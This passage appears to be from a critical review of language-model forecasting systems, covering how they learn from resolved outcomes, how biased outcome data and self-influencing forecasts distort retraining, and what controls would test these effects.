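Chen and colleagues say that reinforcement learning sharpens the model's probabilities, but the reward they define is 1 if the model's most likely answer is right and 0 otherwise. On a yes-or-no question, a correct forecast of 51% therefore gets the same reward as a correct forecast of 99%. Unlike the Brier reward in FutureWorld, this reward doesn't encourage the model to state its true uncertainty, so any gain in calibration has to come about indirectly.

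They built the library of stored skills in three rounds from a growing pool of past forecasts. A skill here is a written procedure, such as checking a particular source for a certain type of question. They then ran the forecaster with each version of the library and once without any skills, using the same model weights each time.

| Round | Past forecasts in the pool | Brier score | Average error on numeric questions |
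|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 0 | 0.135 | 2.80% |
| 1 | 88 | 0.128 | 2.40% |
| 2 | 186 | 0.123 | 2.32% |
| 3 | 262 | 0.122 | 2.28% |

This curve looks much more like saturation than compounding, although Chen and colleagues base their claim that the gains compound on it. The first 88 forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.007, and the last 76 by 0.001. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the slowdown and suggest that later skills cover rare subjects that hardly appear in the test. That may be true, but they also write that about 88 forecasts already provide most of the achievable gain.

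The curve also can't show whether repetition helps, because each round had more material than the one before. A library written once from all 262 forecasts might work just as well.

The bigger problem for this question is that the skills come from a judge model's ratings rather than from outcomes. The judge rates how well the agents searched and checked their evidence, and Chen and colleagues deliberately hide the event's result from it. They argue that a correct forecast is an imperfect sign of good reasoning, which is reasonable because single outcomes are noisy. But hiding the result means that the best-documented improvement in EvoForesight could have been made before any event resolved.

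With the skills, the forecaster's tool calls fell from 32 to 18 per question on questions built from templates, and it was at least as accurate. On open questions, its tool calls rose from 30 to 34, and its average numeric error fell from 3.40% to 2.31%. A library of procedures seems to save effort on familiar questions and lead to wider searches on unfamiliar ones.

Outcomes do affect which questions the software targets, because it looks for the types that the forecaster most often gets wrong. For a women's weightlifting final, it might replace a question about who will win with one about the winner's total in kilograms. The same model's accuracy fell from 60% on the original questions to 53% on the targeted ones, so the targeted ones were clearly harder. The model's probabilities separated right from wrong answers as well as they had on the original questions, so the results were not pure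 chance.

Fine-tuning on the harder questions gave a Brier score 1.6% better than the same fine-tuning on ordinary questions. This comparison isolates the effect of the choice of questions, which is small. Chen and colleagues also point out that the software looks for wrong answers, so it misses a forecaster that picks the right answer with far too much confidence.

All of these comparisons have a proper control, but each tests only one part of the loop, and they use different models and question sets. Their results can't be combined to estimate the effect of the whole loop. Measuring that effect would require running the complete system for several rounds alongside a copy that stopped updating after the first.

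The FutureX leaderboard, which ranks forecasting systems on new questions each week, doesn't fill this gap. EvoForesight ranked first in three weekly tables from 17 August to early September 2026 and lost first place in the fourth. The paper's abstract reports an improvement in rating of up to 195%. That figure matches EvoForesight's lead over the runner-up on 17 August, when the ratings were 1.15 and 0.39, so it probably doesn't measure improvement over the system's own earlier performance. Percentages also make little sense on this scale because only differences between ratings matter. If the leaderboard uses the standard formula, a difference of 0.76 means that EvoForesight would win about 68% of its comparisons with the runner-up. The two systems' average scores were 53.6 and 51.7.

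That is still a good result against outside competition, but the comparison includes no earlier version of EvoForesight.

Chen and colleagues also warn that stability isn't guaranteed over a longer period, and that a skill learned under one set of conditions may stop working when conditions change. The system they describe adds skills to its library in each round and removes none. They suggest that future versions should forget old skills, give them less weight or detect when they fail.

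### A fleet with 96,161 forecasts

The largest record comes from a system that never changes its weights. Ability AI's *New Research — A Measurably Self-Improving Multi-Agent Forecasting System* (2026) describes seven forecasting agents that have been running since February 2026. Each agent covers a field such as energy, biotech or semiconductors and writes 10 to 25 forecasts every four hours. By July they had logged 96,161 forecasts, of which 73,552 had resolved. All the evidence comes from the system's builders, who published their paper on GitHub rather than in a peer-reviewed journal. Vyborov (2026), one of its two authors, explains the results in an accompanying essay.

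The agents learn from text that other programs write. One program scores each agent's resolved forecasts and writes feedback, for example that the agent has been underconfident. If a forecast misses the outcome by more than 0.40, another program records which assumption about the world was wrong. One such lesson is that the OPEC+ countries can change their oil output in less than the three months an agent had assumed. Every agent searches these lessons before making a new forecast.

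The fleet's overall Brier score is 0.194. A forecaster that knew the base rates in advance would have scored 0.217 on the same questions, so the agents have some skill, although one of the seven did worse than its own base rate. These scores don't show whether the agents learned, because they may have been just as good on their first day.

The evidence for learning comes from comparing forecasts by five of the seven agents before and after calibration feedback began in March. Three improved on both the Brier score and the "surprise rate", with 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. The other two, which cover markets and semiconductors, received feedback to be more confident but became less confident, and their surprise rates rose. Vyborov, to his credit, reports this prominently. He attributes it to the feedback being only advice, which a language model can ignore.

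The biotech agent is his best example of success. It repeatedly received feedback that it was about 11 points underconfident, and it raised its average confidence by 7.7 points. Its surprise rate fell from 53.4% to 41.5%, and its Brier score improved.

The surprise rate is a poor measure of this kind of change. If it counts the same misses of more than 0.40 that trigger the written lessons, then every forecast between 40% and 60% is a surprise whatever happens. Suppose an agent correctly gives 55% to a set of events, so all of its forecasts count as surprises. If it raises those forecasts to 65%, only the 45% of events that don't happen count, and the surprise rate falls from 100% to 45%. But its expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.2475 to 0.2575. An agent can lower its surprise rate just by making bolder forecasts, which is what the biotech agent was told to do.

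The improvement in the Brier score is better evidence, but there was no frozen copy of the agents to compare against. The agents wrote their own questions, and the questions before and after March were different. An agent told to be more confident could choose safer statements to predict, which would raise its confidence and improve its score. The agents were also accumulating lessons from failed forecasts during the same months, so even a real gain might not come from the calibration feedback. Three agents got better and two got worse, which is about what one would expect if the feedback did nothing and each field had become easier or harder for unrelated reasons.

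The large number of forecasts helps less than it seems to. Seven agents writing up to 25 forecasts every four hours will produce many about the same oil price or drug approval. Fifty forecasts settled by one event provide much less information than fifty settled by separate events. Unless the builders allowed for this, their confidence intervals are too narrow.

To make this a fair comparison, the builders would have needed a second biotech agent that answered the same questions from March onwards without the feedback. Because their agents differ only in the text they receive, this would have cost less than keeping an old copy of a trained model running. It is too late to add one now. FutureSearch, which enters its own forecasting bot in live tournaments, likewise points out that after changing a bot's prompt, nobody can go back and run last quarter with the old one.

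Vyborov's main finding is that between 93.5% and 99.7% of the agents' error is noise, by which he means inconsistency, and the rest is bias. He concludes that calibration tools address the wrong problem, but the numbers don't support this very well. A forecaster that always states the true chance has no bias but still scores poorly on uncertain events, so all of its error would count as noise. To measure inconsistency, the builders would have to ask an agent the same question several times. Vyborov cites other work that did this but doesn't describe any such test of the fleet.

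Errors in opposite directions can also hide a calibration problem. If an agent's 90% forecasts are too high and its 10% forecasts are too low by the same amount, the errors can average to zero, even though Platt scaling would still improve the score.

The fleet's most unusual feature, a store of 56,347 assumptions about the current state of the world, has a similar problem. Each assumption is stored with the success rate of the forecasts that relied on it, and the software uses recent success to sort assumptions into "strong", "emerging" and "fading". The success rates for these groups are 75.0%, 68.2% and 59.0% respectively. Sorting by success rate produces such an order almost automatically, though Vyborov takes it as validation. A real test would check whether strong assumptions do better in forecasts made after the sorting.

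### Stored lessons with a control

Other systems that store lessons have better controls, though they were tested on past questions. *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps a set of notes for each type of question. Some notes list factors to check, and others cover how far to move the probability. After a week's questions resolve, the model analyses each one again, given the outcome. It compares this analysis with its original reasoning and looks for recurring mistakes when revising the notes, to avoid learning too much from a single event.

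For this kind of system, the frozen control is a version that keeps its starting notes. Chang and colleagues ran both versions through several weeks of benchmark questions in date order, using two base models and two question sets. The updated notes gave a better average Brier score than the fixed ones in all four combinations. The system also stayed ahead of its rivals over a further six weeks of FutureX questions.

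The weekly results show why the control was necessary. Without notes, one model scored 0.130 in the first week and 0.175 in the third, so a before-and-after comparison could have shown performance getting much worse even if the system was helping.

The same experiment shows that hindsight is an imperfect source of lessons. When that model analysed the questions with evidence from after the events, its average score was 0.109, which is better than the 0.150 for its real forecasts but further from zero than one might expect from a forecaster that can read what happened. Chang and colleagues suspect that hindsight makes the model overconfident. The notes are drawn from these analyses, so they will contain some of the same mistakes.

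*ForeDreamer* describes a system that learns written advice and tools for processing search results, and it includes a control for each. The average Brier score on one benchmark was 0.147 when the system learned both, 0.166 when the tools stayed fixed, and 0.177 when the advice stayed fixed. On FutureX, the complete system answered 41.1% of questions correctly. Without learned advice it answered 33.5% correctly, barely more than the 33.0% that the same model achieved by reading the raw search results.

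These effects suggest that a few pages of written lessons can improve a forecaster considerably without any change to its weights. But the comparison is between learning and no learning, so it doesn't show whether a forecaster that keeps editing its advice for a year ends up better than one that stops after the first month. The comparison in ForecastCompass comes closer to answering this, over a period of weeks.

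### Do agents make good use of daily results?

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether capable language models learn from daily outcomes without a special training method. It replayed the news from January to March 2026, after the models' training data ended, and gave agents 330 open-ended questions, such as who would become prime minister of Nepal. On each simulated day, the agents could search the news published up to then, see the answers to questions that had resolved and revise their other forecasts.

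By the end, the best agent, GPT 5.5, ranked the right answer first on about 25% of questions. Accuracy improved over time for all the models, but much of the improvement came from fresh news. When Goel and colleagues stopped the supply of new articles, GPT 5.5 reached only 17.9%. An agent whose forecasts improve as an event approaches has more evidence by then, so it may not have become better at forecasting.

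In another experiment, Goel and colleagues tested more directly whether agents correct themselves. They gave every agent the same bad starting forecasts, from the weakest model, and let it revise them over the three months. The skill score was 1 for a certain and correct answer, 0 for no answer and −1 for a certain and wrong one. As questions resolved, the agents could see that their score was negative. Most improved, but none reached zero, although several had scored above zero when they started from their own forecasts.

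A little algebra shows how simple a partial remedy would have been. Suppose an agent names one answer per question, gives it probability q and is right in a share a of cases. Its skill score is 2q − q² when it is right and −q² when it is wrong, so the average is

a(2q − q²) − (1 − a)q² = q(2a − q).

The expected score is positive whenever the stated probability q is less than twice the accuracy a. An agent that is right 15% of the time and always states 50% scores −0.10. If it states 15% instead, it scores about +0.02 without knowing any more about the world. A negative score is therefore a strong sign that the agent should lower all its probabilities.

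The bad starting forecasts still counted for questions that resolved early, before the agents had much to learn from, and evidence built up slowly, at fewer than four results a day on average. This may explain part of the shortfall, but the agents had been told about the problem and didn't need to infer it from the outcomes.

All three models that Goel and colleagues tested without the ability to write notes did worse than they had with it. The notes contained search findings and earlier reasoning as well as lessons from resolved questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much learning from outcomes helped. Notes also stopped some agents from overreacting to weak evidence. But agents sometimes treated their old notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. A system that stores lessons for years would have many more chances to make such mistakes.

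Goel and colleagues also asked GPT 5.5 each question separately, one day before it resolved, without showing it any earlier forecasts. It was right 31.2% of the time. The version that had followed the events for three months, with access to the same news and to the results of its earlier forecasts, was right 24.8% of the time. The fresh version had only one question to work on at a time, so anchoring on old forecasts doesn't explain all of the gap. Still, three months of feedback did not make up for the long-running version's disadvantages. An operator whose agent has been revising the same forecast for weeks may get a more accurate one by asking the question again from scratch.

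## Which outcomes reach the training set

A forecaster learns only from the outcomes that someone records and feeds back to it. If those outcomes are not a representative sample of the events it forecasts, it learns the sample's biases, and collecting more data of the same kind won't correct them.

### Questions that resolve early

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline. Such a question can resolve as yes on any day before the deadline, but as no only when the deadline passes. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, give the example of whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. The question opened on 17 April and resolved as yes on 20 April, but it could not have resolved as no until the end of the month.

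Suppose a forecaster opens 1,000 questions on the same day, each asking whether a different event will happen within a year. Each event has a 30% chance, spread evenly over the year, so about 300 will happen. After three months, the forecaster has about 75 resolved outcomes, all of them yes. Suppose it also has 1,000 questions with a three-month deadline and a 7.5% chance each.

| After three months | Yes | No | Still open | Share of yes among resolved |
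|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year questions | 75 | 0 | 925 | 100% |
| Three-month questions | 75 | 925 | 0 | 7.5% |
| Both together | 150 | 925 | 925 | 14% |

What a model learns from the pooled results depends on whether it uses the deadline as an input. If it does, it learns the right rate for the three-month questions but predicts that every one-year event will happen. If it doesn't, it learns a rate of 14% for both kinds, which is nearly double the true rate for the short questions and less than half the true rate for the long ones. An operator who checks only the overall share of yes answers will see nothing wrong with 14%.

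A correction layer has the same problem. Suppose the forecaster correctly gave 30% to every one-year question and 7.5% to every three-month question. Every resolved question it had given 30% would have a yes outcome, so Platt scaling would push its 30% forecasts towards 100%.

In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster that knew every true probability. Its forecasts looked too low at every check until the last deadline had passed. He then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, of which only 35 had deadlines still in the future, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 made events look 1.47 percentage points more frequent at any given forecast. Lehmann warns that models trained on such feedback will forecast worse.

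The effect was small because Metaculus had years of finished questions, which a new forecaster lacks. The bias also fades if the system opens the same number of one-year questions each month. After the first year, each month brings early yeses from all the open batches and noes from the one expiring batch, and the share of yes outcomes returns to 30%. But if the number of new questions doubles every year, the noes come from older, smaller batches, and about 38% of the outcomes are yes.

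Questions that resolve early can bias the training set toward yes or no, depending on their wording. "Will the ceasefire hold until December?" can resolve early only as no, while "Will the ceasefire end before December?" can resolve early only as yes. With either wording, early outcomes exaggerate how often things change. The same bias affects test sets, where it can reveal the answer.

### Answers that never arrive

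FutureWorld avoids early resolution because all its questions are due the next day. But it tries to retrieve each answer only once, at 20:30, and drops the question if it finds none, which happens to 35.65% of questions on average. Han and colleagues explain that websites sometimes publish results late and that events can be postponed or cancelled. They regard the dropped questions as wasted computation and lost training signal. Dropping them could also bias the training set if the answers are not missing at random.

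The questions that go missing from the training set are probably not a random sample. A football match that goes ahead has a result by the evening, while a postponed match may have none. A forecaster trained on the remaining questions has few examples of postponements, so it will tend to underestimate how likely they are. The time of day may matter too. If the schedule follows Beijing time, as the date in one of the paper's sample questions does, 20:30 is 7:30 in the morning in Dallas, before the day's highest temperature. Questions about American afternoons and evenings would then go missing especially often.

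Questions about events that did not happen are also easily lost from the training set. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language model agents to resolve 1,499 questions. Some of the hardest required the agents to confirm that an obscure event had not happened, such as the publication of a tender for an undersea cable extension. If the software drops every question whose answer it can't confirm, it loses many whose answer is no, and the training data lean towards yes.

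Treating a lack of search results as a "no" causes the opposite error. For example, one question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or entities connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. The agents running on Gemini 3 Pro got it wrong because they found no search results about it, although the list itself would have settled the question.

"No" outcomes arrive last and are the hardest to confirm. Losing them is particularly harmful because they could correct language models' existing tendency to overestimate how likely events are. Bosse and colleagues found that large institutions almost never carry out a plan within three months of announcing it. The models they tested gave average forecasts between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened.

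As a rough illustration of how much the missing answers could matter, suppose 30% of the answers that FutureWorld retrieves are yes. If the questions with missing answers resolve yes half as often, the true rate for all questions is about 25%. Without any assumption about those questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 55%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates for this kind of data only under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded features, outcomes must be missing by chance, and every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome observed.

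Some of the answers that arrive are wrong. An expert checked 100 of Bosse and colleagues' automated resolutions and found four errors: a false yes, a false no, and two questions that should have been cancelled because the required data were unavailable. Swapped answers pull observed frequencies towards 50%. If 2% of answers are swapped, events with a true chance of 1% appear to happen about 3% of the time, while events with a true chance of 50% still appear to happen half the time. A forecaster trained on such answers would therefore learn to give rare disasters probabilities several times too high.

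### Outcomes that exist only for some cases

Sometimes an outcome is missing because a decision prevented it. A judge must grant bail for the court to find out whether a defendant will fail to appear, and a lender must make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay. The observed cases are therefore not a random sample. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this situation.

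Suppose 100 loan applicants look identical on paper. A loan officer interviews them all and lends to the 20 who seem most reliable, and two of them default. If 32 of the other 80 would also have defaulted, the true default rate is 34%, but a model trained on the loans learns 10%. The officer knew something that the records don't contain, so the model attributes too much of the low default rate to the features on paper.

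When the forecaster makes the lending decisions itself, it can correct an underestimate of a group's risk because it lends to the group and retrains on the resulting defaults. If it overestimates the risk, it refuses the group loans and gets no outcomes that would reveal the mistake, so the error can persist through any number of retraining rounds.

Forecasters of public events mostly escape this problem, because newspapers report who won an election whatever the forecast was. Conditional questions are an exception. Bosse and colleagues suggest extending their system to questions about what will happen if a government enacts a certain policy. Such a question gets a useful answer only if the government enacts the policy, and governments tend to choose policies they expect to work. A forecaster trained on those answers could become too optimistic about policies that no government has tried.

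### Questions that the system chooses

A forecaster that writes or picks its own questions gets no feedback on the ones it leaves out. Bosse and colleagues generated 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. Every question they kept had the top rating for quality, for clarity and for how easily software could resolve it. This filter is sensible for a benchmark, but a forecaster trained on such questions learns mainly about events with clear public records. Its calibration may be worse on the less clear-cut questions that a user might ask.

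Most questions that a system writes from news articles after the fact resolve as yes because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, newspapers report events that happened and rarely mention those that unsurprisingly didn't. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a partial remedy, in which a language model changes the people, places or organisations in a question to produce similar questions with different answers.

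Questions drawn from news can also miss failures. Paleka and colleagues imagine a company that closes in the first quarter of 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been zero. But newspapers stop writing about the company after it closes, so a system that draws its questions from later news is unlikely to include this one. A forecaster trained on the remaining questions will overestimate how often companies survive.

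### Training only on successes or failures

Even with a fair set of questions, a developer can bias the training data by choosing which forecasts the model learns from. Halawi and colleagues had two language models write 16 candidate forecasts for each question and forecast date. They kept only those with a better Brier score than the crowd's forecast on the forecasting site, and fine-tuned GPT-4 to imitate them. They note that this selection can make the model overconfident.

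Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%, the crowd also says 60%, and the model has made two forecasts, 50% and 90%.

| | Crowd's score at 60% | Score at 50% | Score at 90% | Forecast kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (60% chance) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 90% |
| Event does not happen (40% chance) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 50% |

Over many such questions, the kept forecasts average

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%.

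Each selected forecast beat the crowd on its own question, but a model that imitates them does worse than before. Its expected Brier score is 0.298, compared with an average of 0.290 for the two candidates and 0.240 for the crowd. The selection discards 90% forecasts when the event doesn't happen, so the training set doesn't show how badly they score in those cases.

Repeating the process makes this worse. If the fine-tuned model gives 90% six times out of ten and 50% the rest of the time, a second round of selection raises the average forecast to about 78%, and a third to about 81%. Halawi and colleagues propose repeating their method, with each fine-tuned model generating training data for the next.

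They limited the damage by dropping every forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaging the rest with the crowd's forecast before training. In the example, the first step removes the 90% forecast. The 50% forecast enters the training set only when the event doesn't happen, and averaging raises it to 55%, which is slightly too low but far closer to the truth than 74%. No training target can be more than 7.5 points from the crowd's forecast.

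After these steps, 13,253 of the 73,632 generated forecasts remained, and the researchers used the latest 6,000 to fine-tune GPT-4. The finished system was well calibrated, but it combined three forecasts from the fine-tuned model with three from an ordinary GPT-4 model, so the fine-tuned model may have been less well calibrated on its own. The safeguards also require a crowd forecast for every question and prevent the model from learning to disagree strongly with the crowd when the crowd is badly wrong.

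Selecting forecasts by success can still improve a model. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained two models to prefer whichever forecast in a pair was closer to the outcome. Accuracy improved by 7–10% over both the untrained models and a control trained with randomised labels. But ranking a pair ignores how much closer one forecast was, so it can favour overconfident forecasts in the same way as GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

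A success filter can also reinforce a model's existing bias. The model in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicted whether misaligned behaviour would emerge from given training data, and it tended to give probabilities that were too low. For each case, the method took up to 20 attempts and kept the best one if its Brier score was below 0.25, meaning the forecast was on the right side of 50%. This was easy when the behaviour did not emerge, and 87% of those cases produced a training example. Cases where it did emerge made up 26% of the original set but rarely produced a training example. If, say, 30% of them had passed the filter, they would have made up only 11% of the training examples, and the model would have learned to give even lower probabilities.

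Learning only from failures has the opposite effect. Ability AI's fleet writes a lesson about a mistaken assumption only after a forecast misses by more than 0.40. Suppose an agent correctly gives many events a 20% chance. When one happens, the fleet stores a lesson about why it should have seemed more likely, but the four out of five that don't happen produce no such lesson. An agent that follows these lessons will raise forecasts that were already right.

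Training on all the forecasts and taking the size of each error into account fixes both problems. FutureWorld does this with a Brier reward.

### Waiting for the whole group

The surest remedy for early resolution is to group questions by opening date and train on a group only when all of it has resolved. In the earlier example, the one-year questions would enter the training data after twelve months, with 300 yeses and 700 noes. Lehmann similarly recommends ignoring a resolved question until its original deadline has passed. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* applies such a filter to questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site.

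Waiting for a whole group of questions to resolve delays retraining by a year, and conditions may have changed by then. One disputed question can also hold up the whole group, so the operator needs a cut-off date, which means some answers will again be missing from the training set.

Forecasting the timing shortens the wait, and Lehmann considers it the better approach. The forecaster gives a probability for each quarter instead of one for the whole year. After three months, every question has an answer for the first quarter, with 75 yeses and 925 noes, so the observed rate of 7.5% is correct. But the forecaster learns nothing yet about the other three quarters.

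### Modelling the delay

Online advertisers have a similar problem, because a customer may buy days after clicking an ad. If the software records every click that hasn't yet led to a purchase as a failure, it underestimates how many customers will buy. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) builds on a 2014 method that estimates the delay and the chance of a purchase together.

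The same idea works for the one-year questions. Let p be the chance that an event happens within the year. If the chance is spread evenly, a question resolves in the first three months with probability 0.25p and is still open with probability 1 − 0.25p. The forecaster has seen 75 of 1,000 resolve, so the best estimate satisfies

0.25p = 0.075, which gives p = 30%.

This gives the right answer nine months early, but with a standard error of about 3.3 points instead of the 1.4 points from waiting the full year. It also depends heavily on the assumed timing. If institutions wait until just before the deadline, so only a tenth of the 300 events happen in the first quarter, 30 questions resolve and the same calculation gives 12%.

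The 2014 method assumed that the chance of a purchase falls exponentially over time. Yoshikawa and Imai observe that real delays often follow other patterns, so they estimate the shape from the data. Advertisers have huge numbers of clicks to estimate it from, but a forecaster with 75 resolved questions has very little data. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) adds that such methods often assume a stable delay pattern, which is a risky assumption for world events.

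*Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes another advertising method, which records every click as a failure immediately and adds a second, corrected record if a purchase follows. For the one-year questions, this would produce 1,000 noes and 75 yeses, a yes rate of 7%, so the training has to correct for the false noes. This again depends on estimating how many noes will turn into yeses.

### Weighting the outcomes

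If some outcomes are more likely to go missing than others, the training software can give more weight to the underrepresented ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions resolve yes, and the software retrieves 80% of the yeses but only 50% of the noes. The training data then contain 240 yeses and 350 noes, so the rate of yeses looks like 41% instead of 30%. Weighting each outcome by one over its chance of being retrieved counts each yes 1.25 times and each no twice, which restores the original 300 and 700.

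The operator has to know the retrieval rates but can't work them out from the retrieved answers alone, so someone has to look up a random sample of the missing ones. The expert who checked answers for Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes per question. At that speed, looking up all of the roughly 178 answers that FutureWorld loses each day would take about 39 hours, but a sample of 20 would take just over four hours.

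Large weights also add noise. If the chance of observing an outcome is 2%, each one observed counts 50 times. If the chance is zero, weighting can't help. Three months after a one-year question opens, it can't yet have resolved as no, so there are no "no" outcomes to weight more heavily. A lender that refuses everyone in a group has the same problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels, even when the records contain all the relevant information.

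### Asking some questions at random

The remaining option is to select some cases at random and collect their outcomes. A lender could approve a random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. In the earlier example, 40% of the refused applicants would default. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 5 points would take about 96 loans, of which about 38 would default. This method doesn't suit every setting, since a judge could hardly release defendants at random.

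Ordinary practice sometimes reveals outcomes that would otherwise be missing. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that cases are often assigned to decision-makers more or less at random. A lenient loan officer approves some applicants whom a strict one would refuse, so the lenient officer's loans show whether such applicants repay. Outcomes for applicants whom every officer would refuse remain unobserved.

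Asking random questions about public events costs almost nothing. FutureWorld could draw 50 of its 500 daily questions at random from the roughly 2,000 candidates and compare the forecaster's results on them with its results on the other 450. A large difference would show that the selection is distorting what the forecaster learns. But all the candidates come from the same 72 websites, so even a random draw can't measure how the forecaster does on events those websites don't cover.

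## When forecasts change the outcomes or the evidence

A training set with no missing outcomes can still mislead a forecaster whose own forecasts helped produce those outcomes. A forecast is performative if it changes the probability of the event it predicts because people or systems act on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default. If the bank thinks an applicant is risky, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely, so the forecast is self-fulfilling.

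Other forecasts are self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict which patients will have to return soon after discharge. A high-risk prediction can prompt extra follow-up care that prevents the return, which makes the prediction look wrong.

### What retraining does to a forecast that matters

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simple version of this loop. Suppose the event happens at the rate

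s + βh,

where h is the forecast in use, s is the part of the rate that doesn't depend on the forecast, and β is the strength of the forecast's influence. With enough outcomes, retraining sets the next forecast equal to this rate.

In the bank's case, suppose s is 0.2, so 20% of borrowers default if the bank forecasts no risk and charges nothing extra. Suppose also that β is 0.5, so each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the interest rate enough to add 5 points to the default rate. The bank starts with a forecast of 20%.

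| Round | Forecast | Default rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 35% |
| 3 | 35% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 38.75% |
| Limit | 40% | 40% |

Each round halves the forecast's distance from 40%, which is s/(1 − β). At 40%, the forecast is perfectly calibrated and retraining no longer changes it, but half of the defaults happen only because of the forecast. Calibration improves over the rounds, but the expected Brier score worsens from 0.22 in the first round to 0.24 at the end, because an event with a 40% chance is harder to predict than one with a 30% chance.

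If the forecast is self-defeating, β is negative. If β is between −1 and 0, retraining makes the forecast overshoot in alternate directions by less and less until it settles. If β is below −1, the swings grow. Suppose an app forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge. If it forecasts 0%, every driver takes the bridge and a jam is certain, so s is 1. Each 10-point increase in the forecast reduces the chance of a jam by 15 points, so β is −1.5. A forecast of 40% would be exactly right, but if the app starts at 38%, retraining takes it to 43%, 35.5%, 46.8%, 29.9%, 55.2%, 17.2% and 74.2%. At 74.2%, enough drivers stay away to prevent any jam, so the next forecast is 0%. From then on, the forecast alternates between 0% and 100% and is completely wrong every time.

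### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast stable if retraining on the outcomes it produces leaves it unchanged. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable forecast if

ε < γ/L.

ε measures how far the outcomes can shift when the model changes slightly, γ is the minimum curvature of the scoring rule, and L limits how quickly the rule's slope can change. For the Brier score and the simple rule above, γ and L are equal and ε is the absolute value of β, so the condition holds when β is between −1 and 1. Retraining can fail to converge if any part of the general condition is missing.

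A stable forecast need not get the best score. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast optimal if it has the lowest expected score once its own effect on the outcome is included. For the bank, a forecast of h has an expected Brier score of 0.2 + 0.1h. The optimal forecast is 0%, which scores 0.20, even though 20% of borrowers would still default. The stable forecast of 40% matches the default rate it produces but scores 0.24, which is worse.

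The paper's example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it would land heads 60% of the time if the forecast had no effect, and the forecast shifts that probability by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. The stable forecast is 62.5%. The optimal forecast is 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. Exaggerating makes the forecast slightly less accurate but the coin more predictable, which slightly more than compensates.

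The two kinds of forecast stay close when the influence is weak. For yes-or-no events and the Brier score, their bound on the distance between the two is ε, the strength of the influence, so an influence of 0.05 keeps them within 5 percentage points of each other. At 0.5, the bound allows a gap of 50 points, and in the bank's case the gap is 40.

### Can retraining see through its own influence?

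A common worry is that these loops amplify mistakes. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle in which a model's errors corrupt the recorded outcomes and each update reinforces those errors, until the model predicts its own output.

Hardt is more optimistic. He considers a platform where clicks on an item depend 90% on how prominently the model displays it and 10% on the item's quality. With repeated retraining, the model eventually learns the item's quality rather than only its own ranking. In the simple rule, β is 0.9 and s is a tenth of the quality, so the end point is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 times the quality. Each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so 35% of the original error remains after ten rounds.

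If β is above 1, ordinary retraining runs away, but Hardt shows that regularisation can stop this. Regularisation here means a training penalty that pulls all forecasts towards zero. With a penalty of strength δ, the next forecast is (s + βh)/(1 + δ), which converges as long as the size of β is below 1 + δ. Here are two events with an influence of 1.5 and a penalty of 1:

| | Rate at a forecast of zero | Final forecast | Rate that the forecast produces |
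|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Event B | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The final forecasts correctly make A twice as likely as B. This is what Hardt means by saying that retraining recovers the direction of the signal that does not depend on the model. Retraining does not recover the level, since the 20% forecast for A matches neither A's original rate nor its new one. That is good enough for a platform that only has to rank videos, but a forecaster also has to state the right probability. A correction layer can't safely supply it, because raising the forecast for A from 20% to 40% to match the outcomes would push A's actual rate to 70%.

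The result also requires forecasts to influence every event equally strongly, which isn't true of a forecaster that covers both weather and share prices. If forecasts had no effect on A and an influence of 1.6 on B, the final forecasts would be 5% for A and 12.5% for B, which puts them in the wrong order. Hardt acknowledges that uneven influence distorts the direction. His main results also assume enough data to learn each rate exactly and an influence that is linear in the forecast or in its log odds.

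Both views can be right because they rest on different assumptions about the outcomes. In Hardt's model, every outcome still contains some of the original signal. In the worst case that Adam and colleagues simulate, every patient the model wrongly flags as dying does die, so those patients' outcomes cannot correct the model.

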